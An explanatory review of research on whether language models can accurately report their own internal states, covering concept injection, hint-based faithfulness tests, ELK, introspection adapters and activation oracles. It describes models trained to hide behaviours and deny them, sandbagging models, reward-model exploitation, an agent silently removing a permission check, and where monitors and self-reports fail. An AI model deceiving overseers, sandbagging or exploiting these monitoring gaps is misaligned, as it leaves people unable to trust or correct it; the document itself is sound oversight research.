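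They compared reports and estimates by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no linear relationship. GPT-4o scored 0.54 and GPT-4o-mini 0.50. The same models without the fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos and buyers explains very little of the success. Still, GPT-4o's reports were far from precise, since a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

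The reports improved when the researchers trained the models on correct answers for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for decisions in which the models relied only on their original preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

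They caution that fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have trained the model both to choose as Macbeth would and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes high ceilings. The model could then repeat a stored self-description without drawing on whatever drives its choices.

A stored description would be enough for some purposes. A company could use one to learn that its agent generally puts speed ahead of access control. But the description would be much less useful for finding out why the agent removed the permission step from this particular patch, because it would be the same whatever had happened while the agent was writing the patch.

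### Whether a reasoning trace admits what moved the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace accurately explains a particular answer. They ask the same question with and without a misleading hint in the prompt. If the model answers correctly without the hint but chooses the hinted option with it, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the trace from the hinted prompt mentions the hint.

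*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B this way on 398 multiple-choice questions. The most effective hint was a line in the prompt saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. With this hint, the model chose that option on 112 questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the hint. On a question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly connected the discussion with pilgrimage, but switched when the prompt said a "Stanford professor" believed it was about rebuilding trade routes. The model didn't switch when the prompt presented the same wrong answer as the user's own belief.

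In a selected set of traces, 73 per cent mentioned the expert as a consideration. A mention shows only that the model wrote about the hint. The model could write that the professor's view deserves some weight when that view had decided the answer. The hint test can therefore identify a trace as incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer, but when a trace mentions the hint, someone still has to check whether the hint affected the answer in the way described.

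Li and colleagues copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, looking for a place where this would restore the right answer. They could not isolate such a place in seven tests. They don't conclude that the traces were false, because the hint's effect may be spread widely through the model or their methods may have been too limited.

The experiment separates faithfulness from monitorability. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it, from the trace or the answer, better than a simple baseline. Another model, GPT-5.4, served as the monitor. It read 22 cases and correctly picked out the 11 in which the hint had changed the answer. But it also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well. The monitor's perfect score is therefore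 no evidence that the trace was faithful, or even that the trace helped the monitor.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee monitorability either. In a second study, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B look for security holes in code. They found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the model's computation. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, gave exactly the right grade to only 42 per cent of the analyses, compared with the 53 per cent it would have graded correctly by calling every analysis correct.

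In one case DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make a program overrun its memory. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, although the functions in question all stop at the same null character. For the login page, an honest trace would not much help a second model that couldn't tell a sound argument about permissions from a merely plausible one.

### Labels made from activations

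Ji-An and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can report its own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live score computed from their own brain activity and learns to change it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences describing moral and immoral conduct and recorded its activations. They chose a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum like the one a linear probe computes, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its activations fell along that direction. Then they showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one.

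The model scored well above chance and improved with more examples. It did best when the direction came from a probe for morality. It also had some success on directions with no obvious meaning, especially those along which the activations varied most. Its accuracy stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report a small part of their internal activity.

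Singh and colleagues saw that a model could get the labels right more easily, without using any information about its activations. If the label depends on whether the activations look "moral", the model can use its ordinary understanding of language to recognise that the sentences labelled 1 describe decent behaviour.

They tested this in two ways. For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The probe still defined an exact direction in the activations, but the direction no longer matched anything a reader would recognise. The model's accuracy fell to almost what it would have got by always giving the more common label. For the other directions, they trained simple classifiers on the input alone, using the numbers that represent each word before the model processes the sentence. These classifiers matched or beat the model.

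Ji-An and colleagues have a partial reply, because they claimed only that models can report some directions. A direction built from shuffled labels may be one of the many that models can't report. So the collapse doesn't prove that the models have no access to their activations, but it removes the reason to think they do, because the input was enough wherever they succeeded.

A similar dispute concerns *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). They gave models false evidence against something the models knew, such as a text giving Rome as the capital of France. They computed from the activations how strongly each belief was represented, sorted the results into three groups and asked the models to predict which group each result fell into. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that were given only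 two words, such as "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting evidence.

| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Two-word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true belief | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false belief | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true belief | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false belief | 42% | 50% |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal states and found that the reports changed, a result the classifiers don't affect. This supports what Lindsey calls grounding. It is weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because a model's verdict on a film review would also change if someone altered the activations behind it.

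### Holding the text fixed

Ji-An and colleagues had also asked models to move their activations towards one label or the other, and the models often succeeded. The same objection applies, because a model can make its activations look moral by writing a kind sentence.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) ruled out that route by telling the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received an unexplained score from 0 to 100, which it was instructed to make as high as possible. Their standard was strict privileged access, meaning that the model could access the scored quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who sees only the input and output text can't reliably recover it.

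The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. In some sessions a more positive reading raised the score, in others it lowered the score, and in the rest the score was random. If the model could control its activations, the readings should drift towards positive in the first kind of session and towards negative in the second. In tests with a sentiment dataset, they drifted towards positive in all three kinds. If only the first kind had been run, the model would have appeared to be learning to control its activations.

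Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four models, three datasets, five depths within the model and two measures (the probe's reading and the model's own verdict on the sentence). In 45 of them, the first two kinds of session differed by a statistically significant amount in the right direction. The effects were all small and varied between models. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. The researchers fairly describe this as a failure to show reliable control, but they point out that failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

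Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 scores, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But the scores moved by similar amounts when one of these models wrote the sentences and the score came from another model's activations. The models were working out which sentences scored well, which they could do even when the activations weren't their own.

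With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. The other three, including both of those models, moved their scores apart by up to 2 points. That is much smaller than 24, but it was distinguishable from zero, and neither word choice nor chance explains it well. The test measured only control, and a model might be able to report a state it can't change. Still, the result is some of the cleaner evidence that a few models have a little access to their own activations. It also suggests how much of an apparent ability can disappear once the text no longer reveals the answer.

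### Where the known answers came from

In each of these experiments, the researchers had a way to get the right answer without relying on the model's report. Binder and colleagues ran the model and observed what it did. Plunkett and colleagues inferred the answer from thousands of choices, and Song and colleagues had set the temperature themselves. Li and colleagues could compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the hint, and Ji-An and colleagues had the recorded activations.

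So researchers can test a self-report only where they have another way to find out the answer. The company would most like to ask its agent about things it can't check any other way, such as whether the agent noticed the missing permission step and ignored it. To trust the reply, the company has to assume that a model which reports accurately on second characters or ceiling heights also reports accurately on this. There is some reason to doubt that, because the training by Binder and colleagues produced no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Asking the agent whether its reply was honest wouldn't help, because the answer would be another self-report.

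The company could test the agent's self-report better if it knew what was in the agent's activations when it asked. Lindsey's concept injection is meant to make this possible by putting a known pattern into the activations before the question is asked.

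## Planting a known internal state and asking about it

In activation steering, researchers change how a model behaves by adding numbers to its activations. Lindsey adapted this method into concept injection, in which researchers also ask the model about the change.

### From a word to a planted "thought"

A language model computes in a series of layers. Each layer takes the activations from the one before, changes them and passes them on. To plant the concept "bread" at one of these layers, a researcher does the following:

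1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the layer's activations just before the model replies.
2. Do the same with many other words in place of "bread", and average the results.
3. Subtract this average from the bread activations. The prompts differ only in one word, so the difference, or concept vector, mostly represents bread.
4. Give the model a new prompt, which explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in some trials.
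5. Add the concept vector to the layer's activations while the model processes the end of this prompt and writes its reply.
6. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
7. Repeat the question in control trials, adding nothing.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the bread prompt gives (5, 1) and the other words average (2, 2), the concept vector is (3, −1). The researcher also chooses a strength, which multiplies the vector. At strength 2, activations of (1, 4) on the new prompt become (1 + 6, 4 − 2), or (7, 2). In general,

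*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the concept vector and *α* for the strength.

The prompt is the same whether or not the researcher plants anything, so the model can't find the answer there. It could still infer the answer from its own reply, but that wouldn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion. That happened in one of his trials, when he planted "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

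Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it. If the injected thought is "bread" and the reply opens with "yes", the model has not yet written anything about bread that it could read, so whatever produced the "yes" must have travelled through the activations.

### One time in five

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials when it was planted at the most favourable strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the released models claimed to detect anything.

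At low strengths, the models usually missed the concept. At high strengths, it took over the reply. For example, a model with "dust" planted reported a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the concept affected a reply even when the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" planted, one model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

A hundred control trials without a false alarm are good evidence that false alarms are uncommon, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If it were 3 per cent, the detection rate were 20 per cent, and 1 per cent of conversations involved a disturbance, only about one in sixteen reports of a disturbance would be right.

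When the models correctly identified a planted thought, they usually added details. They called the thoughts unusually intense or artificial, and some described emotional reactions to them. Lindsey warns that these details may be confabulated, because he could check only whether he had planted a thought and what it was.

### Disowning a word

In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injected thoughts to the model. He showed it a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in its answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident.

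A model could work this out by rereading the conversation, since bread had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the experiment, but planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. Planting an unrelated concept had less effect, and planting bread after the word had appeared produced no similar drop. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

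When the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Its claim to have meant the word reflected its earlier activations but was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A self-report can therefore depend on an internal state, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires, and still be misleading.

This effect was strongest when Lindsey planted the concept slightly more than halfway through the model, and the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts didn't work here. He concludes that models use different mechanisms for different reports. So if a model does well on one kind of question about itself, a developer has little reason to assume it will do well on another.

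### Whether the model is just inclined to say yes

Injecting a concept might push a model towards answering "yes" to everything. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in wrong answers. But those questions did not resemble the one about injected thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to it. They planted 821 concepts in two large models with published weights, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6 to 53.9 per cent and Llama's from 4.3 to 31.7 per cent. Neither model produced a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

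They then planted concepts in Qwen while asking whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many of the layers where they planted concepts, Qwen answered yes about as often as when the question was about itself, so a "yes" at those layers is no evidence that Qwen detected anything. At one of the better settings, 29 per cent of Qwen's coherent replies affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

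Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects something at the better layers. Their controls also show a weakness in the usual false alarm rate, which researchers measure on trials with no injection. An injection can itself make a model more willing to agree to strange claims, so the rate of zero understates how often a "yes" is wrong.

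Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, tested the explanation differently in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. If concepts trigger a "yes" only by pushing the activations in one particular direction, pushing them the opposite way shouldn't trigger it. They used 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model Gemma 3 27B was fairly good at detecting. For each pair, they subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, then tested Gemma once with the result added to its activations and once with the exact opposite added. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. A push in one direction can't explain those results, though it may explain some of the other detections.

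### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's figure of 20 per cent combines noticing that something is there with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately and found that models were much worse at naming. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent.

Their wrong answers were similar. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong names were "apple" (3,542 of 4,733), followed by "dog" at 6 per cent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, though at only 21.3 per cent. When Qwen is asked to "name a word" with nothing planted, it gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. The wrong names tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had planted.

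Even a correct name may not come from noticing the concept, because the injection itself makes the word more likely, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald found several signs of this:

- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected it about as often as before. But it mentioned the right concept much less often if they had planted it in the middle or later layers.
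- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply. Its correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words when the researchers planted the concept at a later layer.
- When they put the planted word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it, both models got better at naming the concept. Their detection rates improved less.

They compare this with an influential 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people confidently give plausible explanations of their own behaviour without access to its causes. The models' "yes" has some connection to the activations, but the explanation after it may be little more than a guess.

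### A prompt that feels like an injection

Singh and colleagues questioned what the model's "yes" refers to. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered its activations, so a model that can tell only that something is unusual would score as well as one that detects alterations. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" trial, in which they altered nothing but told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

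| Trial | What the researchers do | Would a detector of altered activations report an injection? | Would a general alarm report one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No | No |
| Injection | Add a concept vector | Yes | Yes |
| Gaslight | Tell the model that it is obsessed with the concept | No | Yes |

Singh and colleagues report that four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) often mistook gaslight trials for injections, but their detailed results vary by model. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some detections, and also reported injections in gaslight trials. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in any kind of trial, so it has little bearing on the question.

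The mistake is partly excusable when the model can answer only "injection" or "nothing", because neither answer describes manipulation through the prompt. But the models did no better when Singh and colleagues added a third option for that. Llama mostly chose "injection" and Qwen3 mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options, also failed with three.

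One of Lindsey's experiments seems to point the other way. He planted a concept in a model while it read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All nine Claude models did better than chance at both naming the concept and copying the sentence, so they could keep a planted concept apart from what they were reading. But Lindsey specified in each question which of the two to report, whereas Singh and colleagues asked models to work out where an oddity came from.

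Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, just as a person can notice a tune running through their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning. The gaslight trials therefore don't settle whether the models monitor their own states at all. But a "yes" can't be taken as evidence that someone tampered with the activations, because the trials show that a strange prompt can produce one too.

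### How the "no" becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma for the mechanism. They used a separately trained network that approximates part of each layer's computation and breaks it into features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. The process they traced has four steps:

1. With nothing planted, a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "no".
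2. A planted concept activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and similar turns in informal writing.
3. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gates.
4. With less pushing it towards "no", the model can answer "yes".

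They tested this by changing the features directly. When they planted a concept but reset the gates to their values with nothing planted, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from an injection trial into a trial with nothing planted, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the account predicts. No small group of carriers made much difference by itself, because there are hundreds of thousands of them.

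This resembles a building in which many smoke detectors share one bell, so residents know that a detector has gone off but not in which room. That would help explain why models notice an injection and then say "apple". When the researchers began Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates also had a much smaller effect on its ability to name the concept. Gemma named it in 46.2 per cent of those trials, down from 57.7 per cent. Noticing and naming seem to rely on largely separate parts of the model.

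### A by-product of training

A model that has had only its initial training on large amounts of text can't do this task. At that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3 per cent of control trials, which had no injection, about as often as in trials that had one. Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Macar and colleagues could follow this process in OLMo 3.1 32B because its developers have published copies of the model from each stage.

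The first stage trains the model to imitate good replies. After this stage, OLMo had more false alarms than correct detections. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one. After that, OLMo's false alarms nearly disappeared, while some correct detections remained. The improvement seems to come from the comparison between replies. When Macar and colleagues trained the imitation-stage model on the better replies alone, it still had more false alarms than correct detections, and when they shuffled which reply counted as better, it did no better than chance.

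Training on any one type of data helped to some extent, so the subject of the replies mattered little. The developers weren't trying to teach OLMo to report on its activations, and Macar and colleagues don't know why it learned to. A developer who relied on the ability would therefore need to retest it after every round of training.

Training may also teach models to deny what they could report. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, its detection rate at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a single fixed vector to improve Gemma's reports. The vector raised detection of concepts not used in its training by about 75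 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in trials where Qwen and Llama denied that anything had been planted. They estimated what each model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than with nothing planted, but the last layers lowered them. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that nothing was planted. Macar and colleagues recommend treating models' reports about their internal states as a supplementary signal in safety-critical settings, and warn that methods for drawing out more of these reports could also produce more convincing false ones.

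### Switching off the heads that carry the report

These experiments relied on a language model to judge written replies. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided this by using a task with a single right answer. They showed a model ten labelled words, planted a concept at one word or nowhere, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They looked only at the first word of the model's output. Averaged over six sets of labels, three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. But they also wrongly picked a word in 11 to 37 per cent of trials with nothing planted.

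Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports.

The researchers switched off the gate heads by replacing their output with the output from a run where nothing was planted. The model then answered "none" far more often, even when the router heads still carried the position of the planted concept. In another test, the researchers gave the gate heads the output from a run with a concept planted at one word, and the router heads the output from a run with a concept planted at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent.

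These gate heads differ from the gates that Macar and colleagues found, which are features that suppress a "yes" answer. The two studies still agree that a model can contain information about a planted concept while a separate mechanism prevents the model from reporting it.

Zou and colleagues also argue against the idea of a general alarm that responds to all large disturbances. They replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size, which should set off such an alarm. The results below are for words labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in order.

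| Model | Finds the right word, concept planted | Finds the right word, random vector | Reports any word, random vector | Reports any word, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

Planting the random vectors produced no more reports than planting nothing. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to which vector is planted, not merely to the presence of one.

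The comparison favours the concepts, however, because the researchers searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best and tuned the layer and strength to concept vectors. They didn't select the random vectors this way. Lindsey found that random vectors set off a report in Opus 4.1 in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a greater strength. In two of the three small models, planting a concept also worked best in the very first layer, where the activations are still close to the word the model has just read, whereas Lindsey altered late, more abstract states.

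Even so, an alarm that ignores most random disturbances isn't completely general. The findings fit together if models are more sensitive to some disturbances than to others but have poor access to information about which one occurred. Zou and colleagues count such detection as a possible first stage of introspection, whereas Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such. For someone deciding how far to trust the report, this disagreement matters less than their agreement that the model's activations affect the answer. Neither group has shown that a model can reliably identify the disturbance and its source.

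### From planted concepts to ordinary states

The company with the login page wants to know whether its agent noticed that the patch removed the permission step. Nobody planted that state, and a check for unusual activity wouldn't flag it, because an agent editing a login page would normally represent permissions. The agent would need to identify a particular state among many ordinary ones, and the models in these experiments did worst at identification.

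The models also did much worse without a prompt that told them what to look for. When Lindsey planted concepts in Opus 4.1 and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent when he planted nothing. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept itself. Macar and colleagues likewise found fewer detections and more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention injections.

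Models may be unable to put some of their internal states into words. Zou and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on which representations a model can verbalise. Its title, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, borrows a term from a theory of consciousness, in which a global workspace is a store of information shared by many mental processes. If models have something similar, a representation outside it could affect a patch without the model being able to mention it, even if the model was honest.

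The injection experiments give some indication of what makes a state reportable. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A state can also be strong without being easy to report. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with those they located badly, and found that the size of the change in the gate heads' inputs differed by only about 8 to 22 per cent, while how closely the change matched the pattern the heads respond to differed by 20 to 80 per cent on one measure.

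Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau used no planted concepts in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, and never trained it to describe those preferences. They compared two copies saved at different points in training and found that the model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. In the early copy, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences but at only 0.25 with its own reports. In the later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

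To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the training one layer after another. The later copy's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the early copy's, which suggests that the later copy stored the preferences earlier in the network. This may have let the parts of the model that put things into words use them. They tested this idea on the smaller Qwen3 14B. Training all 40 of its layers hadn't taught it to report accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports much more accurate.

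They then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require reading the report. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. This is better evidence about ordinary self-reports than an injection can give, because the model learned the state it describes and uses it to make decisions.

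A preference with five numerical weights is still very different from whether an agent noticed a missing permission step. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlap, so Atkinson and colleagues can tell the groups apart but can't certify an individual model. They don't treat a low score as strong evidence that a report is false. To use their method on its coding agent, the company would first have to build comparison models whose self-reports it could already check.

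## Models trained to report on internals and behaviour

A developer can train a model to give better self-reports, or train a second model to read the first one's activations and report on them. Both methods need examples labelled with the correct answers. If the labels come from people's judgement, the trained model may only learn to predict what people would judge.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

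*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

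A system that predicts what a hacked camera will show must in some sense have inferred that someone will hack the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so they train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds what the system has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

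| Scene | Stage | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Training | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after the weak AI clumsily covers the lens with a photograph, which people notice | Training | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after a stronger AI hacks the camera in a way nobody can follow | Use | No | No | Yes |

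If people label every training scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score, so the score gives the developer no reason to expect the direct translator rather than the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 scenes, the human simulator scores higher, because it matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 5.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. It considers two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where the diamond has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. A reporter that answers differently must be using something besides the video, although it could still be using the wrong thing.

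The company with the login page would face the same difficulty if it trained a reporter on patches its engineers had labelled. The reporter might learn to report what the coding agent had represented about the permission step, or what an engineer would conclude from reading the patch. These two reports would differ when the patch had a hole that engineers miss.

### Planting behaviours to get the answers

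One way to avoid depending on people's judgement is to train a model to have the behaviour that must be reported. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 682 copies of Llama 3.3 70B so that each had a known behaviour. One added errors when asked to fix spelling, another always chose the cheapest home, and another played down fire risks. The copies fell into eight categories, though most tests used only six for training.

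They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies:

1. Attach the adapter to a copy and ask a general question, such as whether it behaves unusually on certain types of prompt.
2. Adjust the adapter, but not the copy, to make a correct first-person description of the planted behaviour more likely.
3. Do the same with the other copies, using one adapter for all of them.

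The questions are general and the right answers differ from copy to copy, so the adapter can succeed only by using whatever the fine-tuning changed in each copy, not by learning one answer.

A reporter trained this way can also describe behaviours that the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage to discourage this. Another model scored the adapter's reports from 1 to 10, and they trained the adapter to prefer reports scoring 7 or more over reports scoring at least two points lower. They also trained it to prefer the true description over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

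The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly promoting a country's interests. Their makers had also trained them to deny having it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next best tool, and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internals. But the agent could submit ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. A company that acted on all ten could be investigating nine or more behaviours that its model does not have.

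False reports were common in a test on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. UK AISI had built two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods failed to identify reliably. With the adapter attached, these models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their responses. Similar models with other hidden behaviours, but no sandbagging, made the claim in 15.8 per cent. If one model in ten sandbags, a single claim would be right only about 19 per cent of the time.

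The company could measure the rate of such claims more precisely by asking the question hundreds of times. It would still need to know what rate to expect from a similar model that doesn't sandbag, and two sandbagging models are too few to estimate the rate reliably for models that do. The adapter also failed to describe the specific way these two models sandbagged.

The adapter did transfer to models that were unlike any in its training:

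- Nine models would comply with harmful requests if the user encrypted them. From the adapter's answers, another program drew up five guesses per model, and these included the right behaviour 57.8 per cent of the time. The reports never mentioned encryption.
- One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. With the adapter it admitted to 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. It never admitted that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the purpose of the habits.

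Someone reading only the second set of reports would learn about many odd habits but have to guess what connected them. The adapter also did worse on behaviours the original model already had when the adapter's training began. It described two of these in 8 and 10 per cent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when Shenoy and colleagues added the same behaviours afterwards.

Planting flaws gives the developer an answer key that doesn't depend on labellers, who can make mistakes. But the developer has to assume that flaws that arise on their own leave the same kind of trace as planted ones. For the login page, an adapter might reveal that the agent tends to remove permission checks, but not whether the agent noticed doing so in this patch.

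### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about particular activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a few placeholder characters and a question in ordinary English. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation recorded from the target:

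*h′* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, *v* is the recorded activation, and the bars stand for a vector's length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 2, the method multiplies *v* by 5 before adding it to *h*. This step resembles concept injection, except that the oracle has been trained to read the injected activation.

The training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the target had received, such as what tone it should take. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The correct answers all came from text, so examples are easy to produce in any quantity.

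Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them had learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals. On models that follow a hidden extra instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. It had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model in training, so its ability transferred to models unlike those it was trained on. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, it did worse than a method that doesn't read internals at all and simply makes the model finish a sentence beginning "The secret is".

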